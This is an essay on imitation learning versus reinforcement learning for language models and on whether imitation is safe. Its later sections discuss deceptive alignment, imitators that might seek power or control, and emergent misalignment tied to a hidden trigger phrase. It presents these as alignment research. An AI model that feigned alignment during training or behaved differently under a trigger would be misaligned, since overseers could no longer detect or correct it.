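When people can both demonstrate a task and judge it, as with school mathematics, researchers can train one copy of a model on demonstrations and another on scores, then compare the results. But the first copy usually trains on the teacher's outputs and the second on its own. If the second, trained by policy gradient, does better, the reason may be the scores, or it may be practice in the situations that its own mistakes create. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by having a teacher demonstrate in those situations too.

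### How one mistake leads to others

A learner that copies a driver has examples only from the parts of the road the driver used. If it steers slightly wrong, it reaches a position the demonstrations don't cover, where its next action is little better than a guess and may take it further off course. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because mistakes compound in this way, the total error from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length.

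Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's average chance per step of departing from the teacher, measured in situations that the teacher visits. An episode lasts $T$ steps, and each bad step costs 1. Suppose the learner has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of a first mistake at every step and never recovers from it. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of bad steps:

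$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}\quad\text{when }\varepsilon T\text{ is small}$$

The table shows the expected cost for a learner that copies the teacher correctly 99.9% of the time.

| Steps in the episode | Each mistake costs one step ($\varepsilon T$) | The learner never recovers | Upper bound ($\varepsilon T^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
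| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The upper bound is higher than the middle column because mistakes may come early. Since $\varepsilon$ is an average over the whole episode, a learner could make all its mistakes at the first step. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, it would go wrong at the first step in 10% of episodes and lose all 100 steps each time, so the expected cost is $\varepsilon T^2 = 10$.

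Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the learner's own actions lead it into bad positions during training, where it gets low scores. The advantage comes from training in those positions, and the learner could also receive signals other than scores there.

### Demonstrations in the learner's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, removed the mismatch without using scores. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts by training a policy to copy ordinary demonstrations. The learner then acts on its own, and the teacher gives the right action for every situation the learner reaches. DAgger adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats.

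Suppose a policy disagrees with the teacher at an average rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Its extra cost is then at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver needs three steps to bring a drifting car back into its lane, $u$ is 3. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.3, compared with 10 for cloning. If a single mistake can send the car over a cliff, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before. The learner must also be able to copy the teacher's corrections, which may be harder to predict than ordinary driving.

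Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a person demonstrating the steering. The track floated in space, so a kart could fall off at any point. Ordinary cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger training, each with one lap of data, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because it had never seen what to do there, while the player trained with DAgger learned to get free.

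In both games, cloning and DAgger used the same kind of controller and learned from the same teacher's actions. The improvement therefore came from the situations in which the teacher gave those actions. DAgger's drawback is that the teacher has to remain available, so it can't work from stored records alone.

### When plain cloning is enough

The quadratic bound describes the worst case for a given error rate per step. It doesn't say how many demonstrations the learner needs, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this number often doesn't depend on the length of the episode. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the version that language-model developers use. For a teacher that always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

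$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward for an episode, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could choose, and $n$ is the number of demonstrated episodes. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of $R$, regardless of the number of steps in an episode.

Their proof counts episodes instead of steps. The learner and the teacher behave identically until their first disagreement, so if the learner would disagree somewhere in 1% of the teacher's episodes, it will leave the teacher's path in 1% of its own. It can lose at most $R$ in each of those episodes. Errors can still compound after the first mistake, but with enough demonstrations the learner seldom makes that mistake.

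The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner's policies must include one that behaves exactly like the teacher.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn a point, $R$ grows with the length of the episode, and so does the bound.
- Longer episodes must not require a more complicated policy. This usually holds when the learner applies the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it has separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with the length, and DAgger can again do better.

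A teacher whose choices vary is harder to copy. The shortfall then generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and if every step earns a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. Setlur and colleagues' lower bound for imitating a mixture of quick and slow solutions has the same form. However, only variation in the value of the teacher's choices matters here. If a writer varies only the wording and every version is equally good, this variance is zero and the faster rate still applies.

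Foster and colleagues also proved that when only the first two conditions hold, no method that consults the teacher during training can improve on the cloning guarantee for every class of policies. DAgger can still help with particular tasks for reasons unrelated to their length. In one two-step example, the teacher's first action is very hard to predict, but the right response to any first action is easy to learn. A cloned policy has to imitate the first action, while a policy trained with DAgger can get it wrong and correct the result at the second step.

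In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the cloned policy's shortfall didn't grow with episode length for a simulated walker or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow when the task was closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated policy. They gave the learner the same network design as the teacher, which guaranteed that the experiments met the first condition.

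Real learners often don't meet that condition. A small network may be unable to reproduce a person's behaviour exactly, however many demonstrations it gets, and the error that remains at each step can compound over the episode. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case and uses interaction with the environment to avoid the quadratic growth in errors.

### Changing the rules after training

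The best-known comparison of the two signals in language models is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it with changed rules. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows instructions to navigate city streets. It had to answer with compass directions during training and with words such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time.

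Chu and colleagues gave all the models some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more fine-tuning, and measured performance under the changed rules. The figures are the share of problems solved in GeneralPoints and the share of individual steps chosen correctly in V-IRL.

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
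|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The pattern is consistent, but the title's contrast is stronger than the results support. Reinforcement learning improved GeneralPoints by only 3 to 3.5 points, and the model still failed most problems. The drop to 1.3% in V-IRL is much larger than occasional confusion between left and right would cause. The model probably kept answering with compass directions, which would mean it failed to follow the new instructions, not necessarily that it lost navigation skill.

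The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the model trained by reinforcement learning also trained on its own outputs, while the other copied supplied answers. The reinforcement learning model also received written messages from the checking program and could revise its answer in response. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more rounds of revision improved performance under new rules, so some of the benefit may come from feedback and repeated attempts. They also found that reinforcement learning needed the initial fine-tuning, which gave the model a stable answer format.

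Later work suggests that training can narrow the gap without scores or the learner's own outputs. Wu and colleagues' reweighted cloning uses only a teacher's solutions and gives less weight to tokens that have low probability under the model. On a set of olympiad problems, ordinary cloning reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while the reweighted version raised it to 27.1%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data of vision-language models and proposes filtering the demonstrations to close the gap. It also cites evidence that small models can learn to reason better by cloning a stronger model's outputs than by reinforcement learning.

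These results make it unsafe to treat one fine-tuning recipe as the limit of what imitation can achieve, though they don't show that Chu and colleagues' cloned models would have coped with the new rules under better weighting or better data. A more direct test would use the same card game and have a teacher correct the learner's own attempts without scoring them.

### What a model forgets

Training a model on a new task often makes it worse at old ones. *RL's Razor* links this forgetting to how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by *KL divergence*. For a question with starting policy $\pi_0$ and final policy $\pi$, this is

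$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log_2\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the final policy often gives answers that the starting policy would rarely have given. In the prime-number example from the opening section, several final policies are always correct but differ in their distance from the starting policy.

| Final policy | KL divergence from the start (bits) |
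|---|---|
| Always answers 17 | 4.3 |
| Always answers 11 | 2.3 |
| Keeps its original preferences among the four primes | 1.3 |

Cloning a teacher who always answers 17 leads to the first policy. A policy gradient that rewards any prime reinforces the primes the model already favours, so it changes the model less than cloning does and ends somewhere between the other two policies.

A score doesn't guarantee a small change, though. If the evaluator accepted only the answer 17, reinforcement learning would also have to move the model 4.3 bits. And if a teacher chose the four primes in the model's own proportions, cloning would move it only 1.3 bits without any scores. The change stays small when more than one correct answer is allowed and the model trains on answers it is already likely to give. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that where the data came from mattered more than whether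 it included negative examples.

When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about internal company documents, the model lost some of its ability to follow instructions. The lab tried to prevent this by adding chat responses that Qwen3-8B had written to the training data. These worked better than responses from the larger Qwen3-32B, but no mixture fully preserved the ability. The lab then had the model answer chat prompts while an earlier version of it scored every token.

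| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then graded by its earlier version | 41% | 83% |

The last stage restored most of the lost ability without using documents or scoring answers for correctness. It was imitation, since the grades measured agreement with the earlier model, but it graded the learner's current outputs. The documents had to come from outside, because practice on its own outputs would not have taught the model facts it had never seen.

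Training a model on outputs it wrote before training began doesn't give the same protection. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own samples, which on average should have left it unchanged, but it became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The team suggests this happened because each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution. Training on one batch changes the model a little, so the remaining samples no longer come from the current model, and the differences accumulate.

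### A teacher that grades every token

The method that restored Qwen3-8B's instruction following is on-policy distillation. With $r_t$ as the score for each token, the teacher's log-probability minus the learner's, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

On-policy distillation minimises the KL divergence from the teacher, averaged over text that the learner generated, so it penalises the learner for generating text that the teacher wouldn't. Cloning the teacher's text minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over text that the teacher generated, which penalises the learner for missing parts of the teacher's range. A learner too small to copy that whole range can therefore do well under on-policy distillation by learning one of the teacher's approaches well.

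Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration for its method. In both, the learner's own actions create the situations it is trained on. DAgger's teacher provides the right action, while the lab's teacher grades the action the learner took. Each token's grade ignores its effect on later tokens, and the team found that including those effects didn't improve performance.

One example was a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The learner's answer treated it as pure arithmetic and ignored the fact that the ice would melt. The teacher gave low grades to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. A pass-fail score would have lowered the probability of every token in the answer, including the harmless ones.

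On-policy distillation reportedly takes much less computation than cloning, though how much less depends on the comparison. Thinking Machines Lab started with a version of Qwen3-8B-Base that had been trained to copy solutions to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. The team estimated that reaching 70% by further cloning would take about 2 million prompts in total and 9 times as much computation as distillation, or 30 times as much if the teacher also had to write the solutions. Both ratios are extrapolations, because the team didn't run the longer cloning experiment.

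The Qwen team had earlier compared distillation with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same exam after 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. But the distillation figure doesn't include the computation used to train the stronger model it relied on.

In a closer comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's performance in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. Both methods trained on the learner's own outputs, so the difference in efficiency can't be due to the source of the data. However, the copy learned so quickly partly because reinforcement learning had already found a good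 strategy. Someone who wanted a strategy that no available model had would still have to search for it.

Distillation can also fail. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the learner and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the learner hasn't already met in training, so a higher test score alone doesn't make a model a useful teacher. One proposed remedy is to first train the learner to copy the teacher's text, which can make the teacher's approach common enough in the learner's outputs for grading to help.

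### A model that teaches itself

On-policy distillation usually requires a better model as the teacher, but several methods from 2026 use the learner itself as the teacher by giving it extra information. In Hübotter and colleagues' method, for example, a model regrades its own answer after reading an error message.

In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes the feedback. It attempts a task, is told whether it succeeded, and writes two to five brief points about what went wrong or what mattered. The method puts these notes before the original question, and the model with the notes serves as the teacher. The same model then answers without the notes, and the teacher grades each token of that answer. After training, the model should perform well without the notes.

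Liu and colleagues report that a model based on Qwen3-8B scored 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, with 8% of the training computation of a large supervised fine-tuning run and about 3.8 times less than GRPO. They also report better results than on-policy distillation from an outside teacher with 72 billion parameters. This suggests that a teacher close to the learner can be more useful than a much larger one.

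In the simplest case, the only new information from outside is whether the first attempt succeeded. The model produces the notes and token grades from what it already knows, so grading every token adds no information about the world beyond that outcome. Liu and colleagues describe the method as turning one bit per episode into a number of bits proportional to the episode's length, which is true of the training signal but not of the evidence behind it. If the model misunderstands its failure, every token grade may reflect the misunderstanding.

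Detailed grades can also reflect things that don't matter. nrehiew notes in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that self-distillation can heavily penalize a token merely because of its style. Checking the final answer produces far fewer numbers, but they are less biased by incidental features of the text.

### When the differences interact

On-policy distillation and cloning can use the same teacher and give a target or a grade for every token, so comparing them mainly tests whose outputs the learner should train on. Comparing reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation doesn't isolate the effect of how often the learner gets feedback, because the score in reinforcement learning measures success, while the grades in distillation measure agreement with a teacher. In Gernitis's experiment, frequent grades from a larger model helped less than one correctness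 score per episode. More frequent feedback speeds up learning of whatever the feedback measures, so frequent grades from a teacher are only an advantage if the teacher is worth copying.

Testing one difference at a time can still miss part of the effect, because evaluations and on-policy data can be far more useful together than either is alone. Foster and colleagues showed this with a family of two-step tasks in which the teacher's behaviour is complicated but the values of its actions are simple. A learner that gets the values of all available actions in situations it has reached itself needs only a few episodes, however complicated the teacher is. The number it needs grows with the complexity of the teacher's behaviour if it gets those values only for the teacher's recorded episodes, or if it visits its own situations but the teacher only names an action there. Foster and colleagues acknowledge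 that the tasks are artificial.

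## What imitation offers for alignment, and where it fails

A developer may reasonably choose the weaker or slower of two training methods if it is safer. The safety case for copying people is that an imitator has no score to game. A learner that maximises a score can exploit any mistake in it, and gets better at finding mistakes as it becomes more capable. Cloning only pushes a learner towards its demonstrations, so a more capable imitator should resemble people more closely. If people in its position would not seize power or deceive their colleagues, an accurate copy should not either.

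### The copycat

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it, which he calls a copycat. He finds the proposal more sensible than it first appears. To define what a person would do in a robot's situation, he suggests having the person operate the robot by remote control, so that their outputs take the same form as the robot's. The robot can still predict the person's behaviour from its sensor readings, even if the person knows things the sensors don't record. Predicting the person also need not be a roundabout way to solve the person's problem, because the predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods, such as a planning algorithm that helps it guess which plan the person will choose.

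A copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano values this because it rules out most catastrophes in a simple, easily understood way.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved a formal version in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one model predicts that a driver turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, while another predicts 60% and 40%. The imitator turns left 60% of the time, turns right 10% of the time and asks the driver to act the other 30%. As it sees more of the driver's choices, the models agree more and it asks less often.

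The theorem sets an upper limit on the probability of an event with the imitator in charge, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, but the demonstrator must be safe and the imitator's models must include an accurate one. A neural network trained by ordinary cloning has no such set of models to compare, so it lacks a signal for when to request help from the demonstrator.

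### Could an imitator cause human extinction?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

- No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
- Very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction.
- A learner that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one.
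- An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

The first premise is true, but no human has ever been able to take total control, so history is weak evidence of how many would do it if they could. An imitator with only human abilities couldn't do it either, so its weakness would protect people as much as its restraint. This objection is weaker against the second premise, because even a tyrant usually wants subjects, and extinction would include the tyrant's own family. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect safety from extinction than from tyranny.

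Cohen and Hutter then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which describe some part of the imitator that pursues a goal of its own. One goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), about a machine that only answers questions. Yudkowsky points out that a person who says "7:30" when asked the time doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but relies on a complicated brain that implicitly wants to answer. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, predicting people accurately sometimes requires choosing what to attend to, and those choices serve the goal of accuracy. Because most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and all its resources, the part that directs attention would try to gain control.

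Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have to believe that its choices affect the physical computer and, through it, the rest of the Earth, and that it has no reason to form this belief. It could instead believe that its choices affect only the calculation that produces the prediction. Both beliefs fit its experience, because engineers build computers so that an unfinished calculation doesn't disturb anything outside. But the belief about the Earth is more complicated, since it needs an account of how each possible choice would change the world. Knowing a great deal about the Earth doesn't supply that account, and the part's work is over once the prediction is made.

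Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives a different reason for concern. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a learner that copies them should end up with a similar planning process, but probably not exactly the same one. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the learner infers a similar process without the limit. The learner could then have a reason to acquire power even if the person had no such reason. Krueger was very uncertain how much this mattered. He noted that errors in copying might be fairly harmless and that developers could restrict learners to models that don't plan.

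The reply is that human data almost always contradict the hypothesis that people are unlimited planners. For example, someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. Cohen and Hutter argue that a learner clever enough to take over the world could tell ordinary human planning from unlimited planning. It might still treat people as ordinary planners in most situations and perfect planners in a few, but that explanation would be more complicated than treating them as ordinary throughout.

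In a 2019 online discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger also suggested that because neural networks often seem to learn in sudden steps, a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. More data would correct the mistake, so the danger is mainly with systems that act in the world before training ends, or in situations the data don't cover.

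Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment* in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training might produce a model that contains a planner with its own goal. If the planner understands that training will change it if its outputs are bad, it will produce good outputs until training ends, then pursue its goal. During training, its outputs would be as good as an honest model's. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that this might happen.

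Cohen and Hutter observe that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons to doubt the imitation version. First, training selects the planner only for the accuracy of the current prediction, so the planner has no need to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next change to the network's parameters. Second, the planner couldn't protect itself. The network must contain some component that predicts human behaviour, and during training the planner can only usefully approve that component's output. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should replace the planner or put its parameters to better use. Cohen and Hutter are less confident of the second reason because it depends on the network's design, especially on whether the two components share parameters.

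The dispute over what the planner would believe is harder to settle for language models, which learn from text that includes descriptions of how developers train and deploy them. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator must know about the world, but they doubt that imitation would lead a part of the imitator to apply this knowledge to its own choices. Experiments on the beliefs of trained models could provide evidence on this point, but Cohen and Hutter's argument about self-protection would stand even if their doubt were wrong.

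### Imitation followed by scores

The extinction argument applies to systems that learn only by imitation, but most leading language models are then trained with reinforcement learning. For example, an agent that copied Pac-Man players who were kind to the ghosts would probably stop being kind once it was trained to maximise the game's score.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which reduces the trained policy's reward as its behaviour moves away from the imitator's. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this safeguard is unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy, meaning a model that weighs hypotheses about that policy by their probability.

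A penalty on KL divergence from an imitator can fail to prevent actions that the trusted person being imitated would never take. If a policy always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability $q$, its divergence from the imitator is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. A perfect copy of the person would give such an action probability zero, so the divergence would be infinite. A real imitator is trained on limited evidence, which can't rule the action out. If it gives the action a probability of one in a million, the divergence is only about 20 bits, or 0.002 bits per token over an answer of 10,000 tokens. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for that.

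### A robot that can only copy the failures

Christiano ultimately rejects the copycat because most realistic systems can't match people exactly. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. The table compares these two options on several measures of imitation, assuming that the robot's failures look just like the person's.

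| What the robot does | Chance it does the same as the person | KL divergence from the person | Chance that an ideal judge can tell them apart from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always knocks the pile over | 5% | 4.3 bits | 97.5% |
| Always stacks the blocks slowly | 0% | Infinite | 100% |

Failing every time is a better imitation of the person than succeeding slowly, by every measure. But the designers want slow success, which the person never demonstrates, and a simple score for a finished stack would favour it. Christiano concludes that the copycat isn't guaranteed to do only what its user would do, and that its designers shouldn't want such a guarantee. Its behaviour will depend on how it approximates a user it cannot match.

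The person who started *Just Imitate Humans?* replied that a good predictor will learn whatever human behaviour it can. On this view, asking for slow success means asking for a safe agent that solves the task, which would be better than an imitator. This is a fair answer if the robot's failures are harmless, but they may not be. A car that brakes too slowly to copy a driver's emergency stops might match the driver's record most closely by reproducing the crashes.

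Christiano's response was to return to maximising either the outcome or, as in his proposal for approval-directed agents, a rater's opinion of each action. He still thought direct imitation was worth trying to repair, because maximisation has safety problems too.

### People with more time and more help

An imitator can copy people who have assistance, so a teacher's unaided skill limits it less. Christiano suggests that a person could direct an AI that performs basic motions, and that a second AI could learn from records of this how to combine the motions into a complex task. The person and the second AI could then demonstrate an even harder task together.

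Other proposals aim to give people more time to work on alignment. Developers could train a model to imitate a researcher they trust, then run it much faster than a human thinks, or run many copies of it. If the model were accurate and did the work the researcher would have done, its chance of success should be at least as good as the researcher's. This is less certain if the copies work in an arrangement no human team has tried, such as one where each copy divides its question among further copies.

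Yudkowsky objects that someone would build dangerous AI by an easier route before anyone could make accurate enough copies of a researcher, and that inaccurate copies become lethal when they do enormous amounts of work. If a copy departed seriously from the researcher's judgement once in every 1,000 years of simulated work, a million years of work would contain about 1,000 serious departures.

Hubinger agrees that nobody should amplify a model just because it behaves like a trusted person, since some other goal might produce similar behaviour. He defends amplifying a model whose actual objective is to imitate what the person would do with much more time and help. An ordinary agent with this objective might still gather computing power to make its imitation more accurate. Hubinger thinks designers could avoid this by defining the objective over the model's own actions instead of over states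 of the world, provided that its concept of its own actions stays the same whatever it learns. He argues that such imitators are simple enough to be a realistic target for training.

Hubinger and Cohen disagree about what training on demonstrations will produce. Cohen and Hutter expect it to favour a plain predictor. Hubinger wants separate grounds for confidence about what the model is trying to do, and choosing a safe target gives no way to check that training has achieved it.

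*Just Imitate Humans?* discusses a larger scheme. Developers would record households of people working at a computer, learn to predict their keystrokes, and run enough fast copies to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a later version, the system asks the real people to act whenever it expects to learn more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ from their next action. Let $w_i$ be its current confidence in model $i$ of the household, $\pi_i$ that model's prediction, and $\bar\pi$ the weighted average of all the predictions. The expected information from the next action is

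$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\bar\pi)$$

None of these terms is negative, so if their sum is below $\varepsilon$, the term for the true model is too. That term is the divergence between the household and the copy multiplied by $w_{\text{true}}$, so the divergence is below $\varepsilon/w_{\text{true}}$. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.001$ bits and 10% confidence in the true model, the divergence is below 0.01 bits.

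Wei Dai, a longtime participant in such debates, objected that a human copy accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than human-level AI in general, and needs more specialised data. An agent that pursues a goal needs to model people only as closely as its goal requires, whereas an imitator may waste effort on irrelevant human quirks. Someone could therefore build a dangerous agent before anyone could build safe copies. The scheme's proposer answered that taking over the world would also require a good model of people, including how they reason about strategy. Wei Dai replied that a dangerous agent would need only a very rough idea of human values, as long as it knew that people would oppose it.

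He also worried about the people being copied. People who are harmless in ordinary life may not be safe in extreme situations, and holding power over billions of copies could corrupt those in charge. The copies might work out what they are, which no recorded person has had to face. They could panic on noticing that their memories were invented, or develop ambitions of their own. The proposer replied that uncertain copies would hand control back to the real people, and that well-adjusted people were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even in very strange situations.

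When control returns to the real people, they don't remember what the copies have been doing and would have to rely on notes. Accurate copies of them would therefore also act as though they had no memory of their earlier work. Wei Dai thought this would make the copies worse programmers than ordinary people. He remained sceptical of the scheme, though no more than of other approaches to alignment, and thought it might be worth pursuing as one of several.

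### Answers without the knowledge behind them

Language models can copy a person's confident tone more easily than the knowledge behind it. In a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, Schulman argued that cloning therefore encourages models to *hallucinate*, or confidently state things that are false.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist, and an annotator who knows the date writes it down. If the model learned that date in pretraining, the demonstration trains it to give answers it has learned. If it didn't, the demonstration trains it to state a date whenever someone asks for one, even if it hasn't learned the correct one. If the annotator writes "I don't know" instead, a model that has learned the date is trained to withhold it. The right demonstration therefore depends on what the model has already learned, which the annotator can't see.

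A score can allow for the learner's knowledge because it grades the learner's own answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. A learner that is right with probability $p$ expects to earn

$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

by answering, so answering pays only if $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer when it is more than 75% sure. The person who sets the penalty doesn't need to know how sure the model is about any particular question.

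Developers can also use demonstrations to avoid the problem, by testing what a model knows and writing "I don't know" only for the questions it fails. That test evaluates the model's answers, so the demonstrations contain information from scores.

### A model that learned only to refute

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained the same model by copying and then by scoring, on a task where it sometimes has to hold back. They removed one assumption at a time from university-level theorems to produce false statements, and built a short program for each statement to check proposed counterexamples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples, then continued with GRPO on about 3,500 further false statements.

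The training runs used two kinds of score. The outcome-only score gave 1 point for an example that contradicted the statement's conclusion, 0 for a wrong example or for answering "none", and −1 for an answer the program couldn't read. The other score gave partial credit for each assumption the example satisfied, and penalised "none". The table shows one training run with each score, tested on 201 new false statements and 347 true theorems.

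| Training | Valid counterexamples to false statements | True theorems recognised, in the training format | True theorems recognised, when asked "true or false?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Copying | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| Copying, then partial-credit score | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| Copying, then outcome-only score | 50% | 65% | 84% |

After copying, the model tried to refute every statement. Given a true theorem about when a limit of continuous functions is continuous, it offered the functions $x^n$ as a counterexample, though they don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Its answers to false statements had the right form but were often wrong. The share that met the remaining assumptions but didn't contradict the conclusion rose from 1% to 31%. Recognition of true theorems in the training format fell to zero in all four Qwen runs and in a model from another family, Gemma-3-4B.

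Schulman's argument predicts this failure, but the training data exaggerated it. Every demonstration contained a counterexample, so the model never saw anyone decline to give one. Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that adding true theorems to the data would remove the effect. When asked whether true theorems were true, the untrained model gave no verdict on 62% of them because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so its restraint was not a sign of good judgement.

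The scored training contained no true theorems either, so the improvement must have come from how the scores treated "none". Under the outcome-only score, "none" earned as much as a wrong example, without the risk of losing a point for an unreadable one. Under the partial-credit score, a wrong example could earn 0.35 points, while "none" lost 0.20. The models declined to answer 10% of the false statements after outcome-only training, 2% after partial-credit training and 0% after copying. Across four runs, the outcome-only models recognised 33 percentage points more of the true theorems in the training format. When the question was simply "true or false?", their average lead was only 4 points, and they trailed in one run.

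### Scores that reward guessing

A score can therefore discourage honesty too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument about language models in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". In the formula above, $c$ is then 0, and any guess is worth making, however unlikely it is to be right. Developers who train or select models by such tests favour those that guess when they don't know the answer.

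*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 9, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure. This works if the model can judge its own confidence and the grader can recognise mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues also trace some false statements to pretraining, which is imitation of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has seen too rarely to remember. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. So a model can imitate human writing very well overall and still make up dates. Whether later training reduces these errors depends on how its demonstrations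 or scores treat "I don't know".

### Flawed code and a change of character

Copying demonstrations can also change behaviour that the demonstrations don't cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

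In a control experiment, the user said they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. The flawed code was similar, but the wider misbehaviour didn't appear. The model had evidently learned from what the demonstrations implied about the writer's intentions. Betley and colleagues could also tie the effect to a trigger phrase, so that the model behaved normally without the phrase and tests that didn't include it would not reveal the problem.

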